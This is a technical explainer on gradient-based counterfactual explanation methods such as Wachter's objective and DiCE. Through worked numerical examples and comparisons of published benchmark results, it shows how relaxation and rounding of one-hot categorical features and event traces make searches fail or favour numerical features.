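# Why gradient-based counterfactual explanation methods struggle with categorical and sequential inputs

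## How does a gradient-based counterfactual search work?

A counterfactual explanation is an input changed so that a machine learning model gives the desired output. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, but would have approved the same application with an income of £45,000. The application with the higher income is a counterfactual explanation of the refusal. The query is everything the model read about the applicant in the original application.

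The loan example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. A modern model can contain millions of interacting variables, and few applicants could follow an account of them. A counterfactual gives the applicant a fact to check or a change to aim for without describing those variables.

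Many methods find counterfactuals by gradient descent, which starts from an input and changes its numbers in small steps, each in a direction that lowers a chosen loss. Income suits this procedure well, but much of what a bank records does not, such as an applicant's occupation or the order in which the staff handled the application.

A counterfactual explanation describes how a model behaves, which may not match how the world works. Wachter and colleagues point out that one can be stated without knowing what causes what. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) give an example in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, which introduced the method DiCE. One of their models uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For a single 22-year-old woman whom the model places below that threshold, they list four counterfactuals, and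 she is married in three of them. They attribute this to a correlation in the data between being married and earning more. The counterfactuals describe the model correctly but are poor advice on how to earn more. Promising an applicant a different result also requires that the bank still be using the same model when the applicant returns, as Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) note in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*.

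### Measures of quality

Most queries have many counterfactuals, so researchers need ways to rank them. The basic requirement is validity, which means that the final counterfactual must receive the desired prediction once every categorical feature is set to an actual category. As a rate, validity is the share of cases that meet this requirement. Mothilal and colleagues count only distinct examples, so a method that returns the same valid counterfactual ten times has a validity of one in ten.

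Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the query under a stated distance. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, uses Euclidean distance for numerical features. For mixed data, it combines this with Hamming distance, which counts the categorical features that differ.

Sparsity measures how few features the counterfactual changes. Published figures need careful reading because papers score it in opposite directions. Mothilal and colleagues compute one minus the share of features changed, so higher is better. Furman and colleagues report the share itself, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses a plain count, so lower is better in both. A sparsity of 0.2 can therefore mean that a method changed a fifth of the features or four fifths of them.

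A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles inputs that can occur. Furman and colleagues estimate plausibility with a second model trained to predict how likely an input is. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2026) instead uses the distance to the nearest recorded examples. A valid counterfactual can easily be implausible. Mothilal and colleagues found that more than a third of DiCE's census counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because the person gained a degree without getting older.

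The measures also conflict. The smallest change that crosses a model's decision boundary may produce an applicant unlike any real one, so a counterfactual that resembles the people the bank sees may require a larger change.

### Wachter's objective, and one step of the search

In its plainest form the task is to find the input $x'$ nearest to the query $x$ for which the model's output $f(x')$ equals a target $y'$. Gradient descent needs a single quantity to minimise, so Wachter and colleagues turn the condition on the output into a penalty:

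$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term is large when the prediction is far from the target, and the second is the distance between $x'$ and the query. The weight $\lambda$ controls their relative importance. In practice, the search solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the prediction is close enough to the target. The method is the same as in ordinary training, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the model's weights fixed.

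For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a value of that feature and its median:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Dividing by the MAD makes features with different units comparable, and a sum of absolute values tends to leave many features unchanged. The choice of distance has large effects. In a test on law students, the goal was to find changes that would have given a student an average predicted first-year grade. One student had a prior grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3. With a squared distance and no scaling, the search returned a grade-point average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

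A single step of the search is easy to do by hand. Take a toy loan model that reads only income $x$, in thousands of pounds:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2(x-45)}}$$

The model approves when its output is 0.5 or more, which happens at incomes of £45,000 and above. The query is an income of £30,000, for which the output is 0.05. Let the target be 1, the MAD of income be £10,000, and $\lambda$ be 10. Searches of this kind start from a random point, here £35,000.

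At £35,000 the output is 0.119, and it rises by about 0.021 for each extra £1,000. The slope of the prediction term is then $10\times 2\times(0.119-1)\times 0.021=-0.37$. The distance term has a slope of $+0.1$, since each £1,000 further from the query adds a tenth of a MAD. The two slopes add up to $-0.27$, so the loss falls as income rises. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a step size of 10 raises income by £2,700, to £37,700. There the output is 0.188, and the loss has dropped from 8.26 to 7.36. The search recomputes the slope at the new point and takes another step.

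With $\lambda$ at 1, the same calculation gives $-0.037+0.1$, which is positive, so the step would go back towards the query and the method has to raise $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 10, the steps settle at about £52,800, nearly £8,000 more than the applicant needs, because the squared penalty keeps shrinking as the output approaches 1, well past the point where the model approves the loan.

Real models have many features and bumpier losses, so a search can get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest. Wachter and colleagues run their search from several random starting points using Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. They keep the best result or offer the different end points as alternatives.

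### DiCE's objective

Random restarts are a haphazard way to get alternatives, since two runs may end in the same place. DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ at once and builds the variety into the loss:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{yloss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K)$$

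The prediction loss, $\mathrm{yloss}$, is a hinge loss:

$$\max\big(0,\;1-z\cdot\mathrm{logit}(f(c))\big)$$

Here $z$ is $+1$ if the desired class is 1 and $-1$ if it is 0, and the logit is the model's raw score before conversion to a probability. Mothilal and colleagues chose the hinge loss to avoid the overshoot in the example above. They argue that a valid counterfactual only has to cross the threshold, and that a loss that keeps pushing towards 1 leads to needlessly large changes. In the toy model the logit is $0.2(x-45)$, so the hinge loss is 3 at £35,000 and falls linearly to zero at £50,000, where the output is 0.73. Past that point only the distance term is left, so a search for one counterfactual stops there, which by design is a small margin beyond £45,000.

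For numerical features, Mothilal and colleagues use Wachter's distance term, averaged over the features. They found no obvious scale for categorical features, since, for example, how common a level of education is has little to do with how hard it is to obtain. They therefore set the distance to 0 if the category is the same as in the query and 1 if it differs.

The last term rewards diversity. $K$ is a $k\times k$ table whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is

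$$K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

Its determinant is zero when two of the counterfactuals are identical and grows as they move apart. The implementation adds tiny random amounts along the diagonal to keep the calculation stable. For $k=2$, the determinant is $1-1/(1+\delta)^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the two counterfactuals. At distances of 0, 1 and 2, it is 0, 0.75 and 0.89, so the reward for moving them further apart shrinks quickly.

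Mothilal and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 1 after trying a grid of values, and used the same weights for every query. With those weights, moving one of two identical counterfactuals a unit further from the query adds 0.25 to the loss through the distance term and subtracts 0.75 through the determinant. Moving it a second unit adds another 0.25 but subtracts only 0.14, so the pair will spread out only a short distance.

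The search starts from random points, with all features scaled between 0 and 1, and runs Adam with a learning rate of 0.05 for at most 5,000 steps. The loss does not include sparsity, because the number of changed features is non-convex and so hard to minimise. Instead, a clean-up step after the search restores numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the counterfactual's prediction stays the same.

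Furman and colleagues still include both methods in their 2026 benchmark. Sanderson and colleagues built GradCFA from the same hinge, distance and determinant terms, and added terms for sparsity and plausibility.

### What the search takes for granted

Mothilal and colleagues assume a differentiable model because the search uses the model's gradient. Neural networks meet this requirement, but decision trees don't, because a tree's output stays flat as an input such as income rises, then jumps at a cut-off. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. This excludes many systems used in practice, since Gu, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *DISCOVER* that tree ensembles and rule-based preprocessing are common in systems that use tabular data.

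The search also assumes that the inputs can change by small amounts, because a gradient describes the model only near the current point. In the toy model at £35,000, the slope predicts that another £1,000 will add 2.1 percentage points to the output, and the true increase is 2.3. Extrapolated to £53,000, the same slope gives an output of 0.50, but the true output is 0.83. Gradient descent therefore takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, which assumes that every intermediate point is a meaningful input.

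Income is a continuous feature, but many others are not. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) notes that Wachter's method treats every feature as continuous and therefore does not directly apply to categorical ones. Categorical features are common. In the four datasets on which Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE, they make up 29 of the 41 features.

### Categories and event traces

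A neural network works on numbers, so a category has to become numbers before the network can use it. The usual way is one-hot encoding, which writes a category as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Housing status with three levels looks like this:

| Housing | Vector |
|---|---|
| Rents | (1, 0, 0) |
| Has a mortgage | (0, 1, 0) |
| Owns outright | (0, 0, 1) |

One-hot vectors are all equally far from each other. Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 would be shorter, but it would impose an order and put a mortgage exactly halfway between renting and owning outright. The midpoint between £30,000 and £40,000 is a salary someone could earn, but the midpoint between the one-hot vectors for renting and owning outright is (0.5, 0, 0.5). A network can compute an output for this vector even though it doesn't describe any housing situation.

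Wachter and colleagues tested their search on law-school data that coded race as 0 or 1. The unscaled search returned values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4, which they called "meaningless". To avoid this, they ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input. DiCE lets the numbers in a one-hot vector vary during the search, under a penalty, and picks a single category at the end.

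Event data takes the difficulty further. Organisations keep records of processes such as loan applications in event logs. An event log is a record of many process runs, and a trace is the ordered list of events in one run. Each event has at least an activity and a time, and often a resource, meaning the person or system that did the work. An invented trace for a refused loan might read:

| Event | Activity | Resource | Time |
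|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submit application | Web form | Monday 09:00 |
| 2 | Check details | Clerk 7 | Monday 11:20 |
| 3 | Call customer | Clerk 12 | Tuesday 14:30 |
| 4 | Decline application | Clerk 7 | Wednesday 10:15 |

Real logs are much larger. The International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence (2012) released one from a Dutch financial institution for a competition. It holds about 262,200 events from 13,087 loan or overdraft applications, or about 20 per application. Models trained on such logs predict how a run will end, and a counterfactual for a trace is a different trace for which the model predicts a better ending.

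In *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024), Stevens, De Smedt and colleagues one-hot encode the activity at each position in a trace before feeding it to a neural network. The resulting vector can have as many entries as the length of the longest trace times the number of possible activities. With 20 positions and 10 activities, that makes 200 numbers, at most 20 of which are 1.

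Of an event's activity, clerk and time, only the time has a sensible midpoint between two values, and even that must fall between the times of the previous and next events. No activity lies halfway between calling a customer and declining an application, and the clerks' numbers are only labels, so 9.5 doesn't identify a clerk. Traces also differ in length. *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics* (2022) describes how a refusal ends the process early in the Dutch log. The counterfactual for a refused application may therefore need events that the query lacks.

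The midpoint between two traces also loses the order of events. In one trace, a clerk checks the details and then calls the customer. In another, the clerk calls first and then checks. If the one-hot encoding of "check" is (1, 0) and that of "call" is (0, 1), the midpoint between these traces is (0.5, 0.5) followed by (0.5, 0.5). The midpoint between a trace of two checks and a trace of two calls is the same.

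## What happens to a category during DiCE's search?

Mothilal and colleagues describe in three sentences how DiCE handles categories. They omit details that can determine whether a category changes, such as the strength of a penalty and the exact stopping conditions. DiCE's published code specifies these details.

### The relaxed search

Suppose a bank records housing with two levels, renting and owning outright. An applicant who rents has the one-hot vector (1, 0). During the search, DiCE lets both numbers take any value from 0 to 1, so the vector can pass through points such as (0.7, 0.3). This approach, called a relaxation, lets DiCE use gradients to search, since small changes in the numbers now produce small changes in the model's output.

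DiCE's code for the machine learning library TensorFlow 1 starts the search at the query by default, rather than at a random point, so the applicant's housing begins at exactly (1, 0). Each step then lowers the loss described in the previous section, with two adjustments for categories.

Gradient descent can't use the DiCE paper's 0-or-1 distance for categories, because that distance is flat except where it jumps. The code instead sums the absolute changes in the encoded numbers and divides by the number of encoded columns. Changing completely from renting to owning moves two numbers by 1 each, which adds 2 to the sum before the division.

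The other adjustment is a penalty that applies when the levels $v_j$ of a category do not sum to 1:

$$0.1\times\Big(\sum_j v_j-1\Big)^2$$

Mothilal and colleagues call for a "high penalty", but the library's default weight is only 0.1. At (1, 1), where the applicant would be both fully renting and fully owning, the penalty adds 0.1 to the loss. The prediction loss is often 2 or more at the start of a search, so it can easily outweigh the penalty.

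The penalty also constrains only the sum of the levels, so (0.5, 0.5) incurs no penalty, just like (1, 0). Its slope is the same for every level, so it pushes all the levels up or down together and never moves weight from one to another. For a point $(a, b)$, a penalty on $a(1-a)+b(1-b)$ would single out the real categories, since it is zero only when both numbers are 0 or 1. But it would rise as the search moved from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so it would tend to keep the search at the category where it began.

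After each step, the code clips each number separately, resetting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. It therefore leaves (1, 1) and (0, 0) unchanged.

### Rounding and stopping

The code gets back to a real category by setting the largest number to 1 and the others to 0. If two categories tie, it picks the one in the earlier column, unless the user has asked for a random choice. For numerical features, it only rounds to the precision of the data, such as whole years of age.

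After every step, the code rounds a copy of the numbers, runs the model on that copy, and saves it as a backup if the model gives the desired prediction. The search continues from the unrounded numbers. If `project_iter` is set above 0, the code writes the rounded values back into the search at that interval, but the default is 0.

At DiCE's usual learning rate, Adam moves each number by roughly 0.05 per step, so a category needs about ten steps to reach the midpoint between two levels. If the code wrote the rounded values back every five steps, the category would get only about halfway to the midpoint before returning to its starting level each time.

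The search runs for at least 500 steps, then stops once the loss changes by at most 0.00001 between steps and the rounded copy is valid. Otherwise, it stops at 5,000 steps. The code then rounds the final numbers for good. If the result is invalid, it uses the backup, and if there is no backup, it reports that it found no counterfactuals.

The backup is less reliable when the user asks for several counterfactuals at once. The code saves a backup only at a step where every counterfactual in the set is valid after rounding, so one that stays invalid can prevent the code from saving the others.

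The PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 versions of DiCE use the same penalty, clipping, rounding and backup, with the same default settings.

### A two-level example

Let $a$ be the number for renting and $b$ the number for owning, and suppose the bank's model computes this logit:

$$\mathrm{logit}=1.5-2.5a+2.5b$$

For a renter the logit is −1 and the output is 0.27, so the model rejects the application. For an owner the logit is 4 and the output is 0.98, so changing the category alone reverses the decision by a wide margin.

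The simplest version of the search uses plain gradient descent on the hinge loss alone. Until the logit reaches 1, the hinge loss has a slope of 2.5 for $a$ and −2.5 for $b$, so with a step size of 0.02, each step lowers $a$ and raises $b$ by 0.05 each.

| Steps taken | $(a, b)$ | Logit | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | (0.6, 0.4) | 1 | 0 |

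After eight steps the hinge loss is zero and the search has no gradient to follow. The model's output at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.73, an approval. The two numbers sum to 1, so the penalty is zero, and both lie between 0 and 1, so clipping doesn't change them. But 0.6 is larger than 0.4, so rounding returns (1, 0), which is the original application, and the model rejects it again.

The counterfactual is invalid because the rounded point doesn't receive the desired prediction, even though the relaxed point does. A low final loss shows only that the relaxed search succeeded.

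Adding the distance term doesn't change where the search settles. Moving past (0.6, 0.4) increases the distance from the query without lowering the hinge loss, so the distance term pulls the search back to that point.

### When rounding undoes the change

The example follows a general rule. Let $s$ be the logit at the query and $G$ the amount by which a full swap to the new category would raise it. Let $t$ be the share of the swap that the search has completed, so that the vector is $(1-t,\,t)$. If the model is linear in these numbers, the logit at that point is $s+Gt$. The hinge loss reaches zero when the logit reaches 1, which gives

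$$t=\frac{1-s}{G}$$

Rounding undoes the change if $t$ is below 1/2. If $t$ is above 1, clipping stops the search at the new category before the logit reaches 1, the hinge loss's margin. The swap may still be valid, since validity only requires a logit of 0 or more. The table shows what happens to a query with a logit of −1.

| Effect of a full swap, $G$ | Search stops at $t$ | Category after rounding | Logit after rounding | Logit of a full swap |
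|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | Original | −1 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.40 | Original | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.67 | New | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 (clipped) | New | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 (clipped) | New | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Rounding is most likely to undo a swap when the category matters most to the model, which is the opposite of what one would want. The stronger the category's effect, the less of the swap the search needs to make before the hinge loss reaches zero, and a small partial swap rounds back to the original category. Swaps with a moderate effect survive rounding. In the last row, the swap is too weak to reverse the decision, so no search over this feature alone could succeed.

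The hinge loss causes this early stop. Stopping early prevents needless changes to a numerical feature such as income, but it may leave a category unchanged. DiCE also offers a logarithmic loss, whose slope stays nonzero however high the logit goes. In the housing example, with the default weight on distance, the search with that loss settles at about (0.36, 0.64), which rounds to owning. However, the logarithmic loss also pushes numerical features further than they need to go.

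The rule assumes that the two levels have equal and opposite slopes, so that one falls as fast as the other rises. If the logit is instead $-1+3b$, with no direct effect from $a$, a full swap still adds 3, which counts as a success under the rule. But the hinge loss has no slope for $a$, and the search goes to (1, 0.67), which rounds back to renting.

The numbers now sum to 1.67, which the penalty should correct. Whether it does depends on how many encoded columns the dataset has, so the same swap on the same model can succeed or fail because of columns unrelated to housing. Lowering $a$ reduces the penalty by about 0.13 per unit. If housing is the only feature, it also increases the distance term by 0.25 per unit, so $a$ stays at 1. With 30 encoded columns, the distance term increases by only 0.017 per unit, because the code divides it by the number of columns. The penalty then outweighs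 the distance term, $a$ falls to about 0.42, and rounding picks owning.

### More levels and more features

Most categorical features have more than two levels, so the search can spread the weight it takes from the original level across several others. Suppose the applicant rents, and three other kinds of housing would each raise the logit by 5 points. The search still has to move only 0.4 away from renting, but it now splits that amount among three levels and ends near (0.6, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13), which sums to 1 and rounds to renting.

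Rounding picks a new level only if its weight exceeds the original's. When a fraction $t$ of the swap is complete, $m$ equally good alternatives each have a weight of only $t/m$, so rounding keeps the original until $t$ exceeds $m/(m+1)$. This threshold is 1/2 with one alternative, 3/4 with three and 9/10 with nine. These figures are the worst case, because real alternatives rarely have identical effects and plain gradient descent gives more weight to the better ones.

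Several categorical features can share the work in a similar way. If $p$ features each have the effect $G$, the search moves all of them together and each stops at

$$t=\frac{1-s}{pG}$$

With a starting logit of −1 and an effect of 3, a single feature stops at 0.67, which rounds to 1, so its category changes. Two such features stop at 0.33 each and round back to 0, so neither category changes, although changing either one completely would have given a logit of 2. Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on German credit data with 15 categorical features, so the search could spread a change across many features and move each too little to survive rounding.

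By contrast, numerical features in such a mixture keep nearly all of their change after rounding. This may contribute to feature-type bias, the tendency to change numerical features when categorical ones matter as much or more (see the next section).

### Momentum can rescue the search

The examples so far use plain gradient descent, but DiCE uses Adam. Adam follows a running average of recent slopes, divided by their typical size, so it keeps moving for a while after the current slope has dropped to zero.

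This is enough in the two-level example. With the library's defaults and a single counterfactual, the hinge loss reaches zero at step 9, when $b$ is 0.45. Momentum carries $b$ past the midpoint at step 11 and up to about 0.74 before the distance term pulls it back. From step 11 the rounded copy is an owner with an output of 0.98, so the code saves it as a backup, which preserves the swap even if the final numbers round to renting.

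Saving a valid rounded copy can fail when the category has a stronger effect on the prediction. Let the logit be $5.5-6a+6b$, which is −0.5 for a renter and 11.5 for an owner. The hinge loss now reaches zero when the swap from renter to owner is only one-eighth complete. Adam overshoots to about 0.39, short of the midpoint, and falls back. The rounded copy is therefore a renter at every step, so the code has nothing to save. It runs for 5,000 steps and reports that it found no counterfactuals, although switching fully to owner would have made approval almost certain.

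The message with this result suggests trying other weights or another learning rate. Doubling the learning rate to 0.1 works here. It moves $b$ to about 0.59, and the code saves the swap on the way. The model and the query have not changed, so whether DiCE reports an explanation depended here on its step size.

A random start can also help, since it may already lie past the midpoint, and the code can then save the new category at once. When the user asks for several counterfactuals, the diversity term pushes them apart and can move one past the midpoint.

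These rescues may partly explain why DiCE did well in its authors' own tests. Using 500 random test cases, Mothilal and colleagues found that nearly 100% of its counterfactuals were valid on all four datasets, however many they requested. Even the simpler methods without a diversity term could find a valid counterfactual when asked for only one. The hardest dataset was COMPAS, which concerns bail decisions and has four categorical features and one numerical feature. Mothilal and colleagues think it was probably hardest because it has only one numerical feature. That fits the mechanism above, since a search with few numerical features has to rely on categories that may round back, but their experiment did not separate rounding from other causes.

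### Points the model was never trained on

The discussion so far assumes that the logit changes linearly between two categories, but in neural networks it rarely does. Their training data contain only one-hot vectors, so nothing in training determines what the output should be at (0.6, 0.4).

A small neural network can compute the logit $-1+8\min(a,b)$ exactly. The logit is −1 for both renters and owners, so housing makes no difference to any real applicant, but it rises to 3 at (0.5, 0.5). A relaxed search from (1, 0) raises $b$ and reaches a logit of 1 at (1, 0.25), where the hinge loss is zero. This point is in a region of high output that contains no real applicants. Rounding it to either category returns the logit to −1, so no rounding method can produce a valid counterfactual.

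The search can also miss a swap that works. With the logit $-1+4\max(0,\,b-a)$, a renter has −1 and an owner has 3, so changing renter to owner flips the prediction. But the slope at (1, 0) is zero, because $b-a$ is negative until the search passes the midpoint. If the search starts from the query, as it does by default in the library, it never moves. A random start would succeed about half the time, when $b$ starts above $a$.

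A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but swapping one category for another is the largest change possible for that feature. In a linear model, the gradient predicts the effect of a swap exactly, but in a nonlinear model it may get even the direction of the effect wrong. More steps or a heavier penalty would not fix this, because the search would still use a local slope to choose between distant points. One response is to keep the search close to real categories throughout, for example with Gumbel-softmax, which draws nearly one-hot random samples that gradients can pass through.

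### The Brisbane and Sydney example

The DiCE4EL paper, which adapts DiCE to event logs, gives another explanation of why categories cause trouble. In its example, a city feature encodes Brisbane as (1, 0) and Sydney as (0, 1). Gradient descent changes Brisbane to (0.7, −0.9). DiCE then sets the larger number to 1 and the other to 0, which returns the search to Brisbane. According to the paper, this can cause an "infinite loop" in which DiCE finds no counterfactual.

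They are right that rounding can restore the original category and leave the user without a counterfactual. The rest of their account doesn't match DiCE's code. Clipping would replace −0.9 with 0, so the vector would be (0.7, 0). The numbers are also an odd example of a failed move to Sydney, because the second number falls from 0 to −0.9, and it would have risen if the search had been heading there.

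The search stops at 5,000 steps. More importantly, by default the code rounds only a copy, so the search doesn't restart from Brisbane after each step. It can build up a change over many steps, as it does in the housing example, and reach a minimum of its loss, but that minimum may lie between two categories.

Setting `project_iter` to 1 would produce something close to the Brisbane loop. Each step would move the vector to about (0.95, 0.05), rounding would return it to (1, 0), and this would repeat until the step limit. A user would have to choose that setting in any of the three gradient-based versions.

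Other software allows values outside the range from 0 to 1. *Categorical Features*, a documentation page for JuliaTrustworthyAI's counterfactual library in Julia, shows the vector (1.0, 1.1, −1.2, 0) becoming (0, 1, 0, 0). That library also keeps the largest value, so a lead of 0.1 is enough to change the category.

### Which search a user gets

DiCE doesn't always use gradient descent. Versions 0.5 and 0.7 of the library used the gradient search for every neural network built in TensorFlow or PyTorch. Later code uses random sampling by default for these models too, and runs the gradient search only on request. Two experiments that report results for "DiCE" on a neural network may therefore have tested different algorithms, and only the gradient search has the failures described above.

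## How often does the search fail, and which features does it change?

A counterfactual search can fail to find any input that receives the desired prediction, which lowers the method's validity. It can also return a valid counterfactual that changes a person's age, working hours and investment income when changing occupation alone would have reversed the decision. This second result still counts as a success in validity tables, so researchers only see the problem if they count changes to numerical and categorical features separately.

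How often DiCE fails to find a counterfactual varies across published experiments. Its counterfactuals much more consistently change most of the numerical features and few of the categorical ones. The cause of this imbalance is less certain, partly because the studies that report it may not have run the gradient search.

### Validity in the early tests

In 2020, Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on datasets with many categorical features and found nearly all of its counterfactuals valid. Categorical features make up 6 of the 8 in Adult (the census data), 15 of 20 in German Credit, 4 of 5 in COMPAS and 4 of 8 in LendingClub. If rounding often undid the search's progress, the problem should have shown up in these tests.

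COMPAS, which has only one numerical feature, was the hardest of the four datasets, though mostly for the simpler methods in the comparison. This may mean that searching is harder when few features are numerical, but it doesn't show that DiCE fails in that case.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) gives similar figures for DiCE with its default weights. On 200 test inputs per dataset, mean validity was between 96% and 99% on Adult and 100% on German Credit. These results probably come from DiCE's gradient search, which was the default in version 0.4 and still ran for neural networks in 0.5.

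A third favourable result comes from Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, a Python library for comparing counterfactual methods. They report a 100% success rate for DiCE on Adult, COMPAS and the loan dataset Give Me Some Credit, for both a neural network and a logistic regression. However, several methods in the library could not handle categories with more than two levels, so they merged the levels of each category into two, such as "US" and "Non-US". Two-level categories are the easiest kind for a relaxed search, so the result is weak evidence about features with many levels, such as occupation.

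### The 2024 comparison

In *TABCF*, Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024) found more failures when they compared their method of the same name, which searches a learned latent space, with four older ones on five financial and census datasets. Each method had to explain the same 1,000 queries per dataset, all of which the model had placed in the undesired class. The researchers used CARLA's implementations of the older methods.

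DiCE found a valid counterfactual for 93% of the queries. On average, these counterfactuals changed 18% of the categorical features and 85% of the numerical ones.

Of roughly 330 failed searches, about 150 were on Adult and 130 on Bank Marketing, which records a Portuguese bank's sales campaign. Those are the only two of the five datasets with more categorical features than numerical ones, by 8 to 4 and 9 to 7. This fits what Mothilal and colleagues suspected about COMPAS, but five datasets are too few to separate the effect of categorical features from that of the datasets' other differences.

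The gap between categorical and numerical changes was also widest on Adult. DiCE changed 2% of the categorical features, or about one for every six counterfactuals, and 78% of the numerical features, or about three of the four in each counterfactual. Panagiotou and colleagues also counted the features each method used on Adult, and 94% of those DiCE used were numerical. A method that selected features regardless of type would have used numerical ones about a third of the time, since they are 4 of the 12.

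This preference is a bias only if the categorical features matter as much as the numerical ones, so Panagiotou and colleagues compared it with SHAP scores. SHAP divides a prediction among the features according to their influence, which it measures by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations of the others. Education and occupation raised the prediction for some people, as did moderate differences in age and weekly hours. Capital gains and losses did so only at extreme values. Panagiotou and colleagues therefore expected a good method to favour education, occupation, age and weekly hours, the first two of which are categorical.

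SHAP is an imperfect measure here because it divides a person's current prediction among the features, whereas a counterfactual depends on what the model would do after a change. A more direct test would swap each category in turn for every query and count how often a single swap reverses the prediction. Without that count, the 94% figure shows a strong preference for numerical features but not how many of those choices were poor.

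### Rounding at every step

Panagiotou and colleagues blame the imbalance on DiCE's penalty for one-hot vectors that don't sum to 1, and on rounding, which they believe happens after every step in all the older methods they tested. They plot a seven-level category during a DiCE search. The gradient twice starts to move weight away from the original level, but each time the penalty rises and rounding then restores that level.

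This would keep categories in place, but by default DiCE rounds only a separate copy during the search. The penalty is also weaker than their account implies, because it doesn't increase when one level gains the weight another loses. Their plot therefore reflects either a changed setting or modified code.

Their explanation also can't account for all four older methods. The version of Wachter's method they ran holds every category at its original value, so rounding has no categorical change to undo. Another, CCHVAE, samples points in a latent space and takes no gradient steps, but it still changed every numerical feature and 29% of the categorical ones.

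The simplest explanation for why so many features change is the decoder, the part of a generative model that turns a latent point back into an input. A decoder rarely reproduces a number exactly, so nearly every numerical feature comes back slightly different. In their own benchmark, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that two similar methods, CLUE and REVISE, changed many features, and they suggest imprecise reconstruction as the likely reason.

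### How a number crosses while a category stays put

The gradient search doesn't need to round at every step to produce lopsided counterfactuals, because rounding once at the end can be enough. Suppose a bank's model reads an applicant's housing and income. Let $h$ be the share of the change from renting to owning that the search has completed, and $m$ the rise in income as a share of its full range:

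$$\mathrm{logit}=s+6h+4m$$

Housing has the larger effect. Adam moves each number by about the same amount per step, so $h$ and $m$ rise together at first. If we ignore momentum and the distance term, both stop rising when the logit reaches 1 and the hinge loss is zero. The final rounding then returns $h$ to 0 but leaves $m$ almost unchanged.

| Logit at the query, $s$ | $h$ and $m$ at the stop | Logit before rounding | Logit after rounding | Result |
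|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.1 | Valid, only income changes |
| −1 | 0.20 | 1 | −0.2 | Invalid |

For the applicant at −0.5, the search gained 1.5 points, 0.9 from housing and 0.6 from income. Rounding removes the housing points, and the 0.6 from income is just enough for approval. The bank would tell this applicant to earn more, although owning a home would have raised the logit to 5.5 with no change in income.

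The applicant at −1 has a slightly weaker application, so the income change alone is too small to change the decision. The search fails, even though changing housing would have raised the logit to 5. The same rounding step can therefore produce a counterfactual that changes only income for one applicant and no counterfactual for another, and only the failure lowers validity.

A search with many numerical features is more likely to end in the lopsided result, because rounding undoes less of its progress. This would fit the high validity on datasets with many such features, but it is still a prediction from a simplified model.

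### The 2026 comparison

In *FlowCF*, Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026) repeated the comparison with their new method, which learns a direct mapping from rejected inputs to accepted ones. They again explained 1,000 queries per dataset and used CARLA's implementation of DiCE. This time, DiCE found a valid counterfactual for every query on all six datasets.

On average, DiCE still changed far more of the numerical features (89.3%) than the categorical ones (14.5%). The numerical average includes two datasets from physics and astronomy, MAGIC and HTRU2, that have no categorical features. On the four datasets with both types, DiCE changed 83.9% of the numerical features, which is a fairer comparison with the 14.5%.

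Those four datasets also appeared in the 2024 study, so the results for DiCE can go side by side:

| Dataset | Validity, 2024 | Validity, 2026 | Categorical changed, 2024 | Categorical changed, 2026 | Numerical changed, 2024 | Numerical changed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85% | 100% | 2% | 1.1% | 78% | 77.1% |
| Bank Marketing | 87% | 100% | 19% | 16.4% | 85% | 82.2% |
| Credit Default | 98% | 100% | 31% | 17.7% | 90% | 90.2% |
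| Lending Club | 99% | 100% | 18% | 23.0% | 85% | 86.1% |

The failures on Adult and Bank Marketing disappeared, so having more categorical than numerical features can't be enough to cause them. Something else must have changed, such as the network, the data preparation or the software. The success rate of Wachter's method varies even more between studies. On Adult with a neural network, it succeeded for 50% of queries in the test by Pawelczyk and colleagues, 99% in the 2024 comparison and 95% in the 2026 one. A validity figure from one experiment is therefore an unreliable guide to how either method performs in general.

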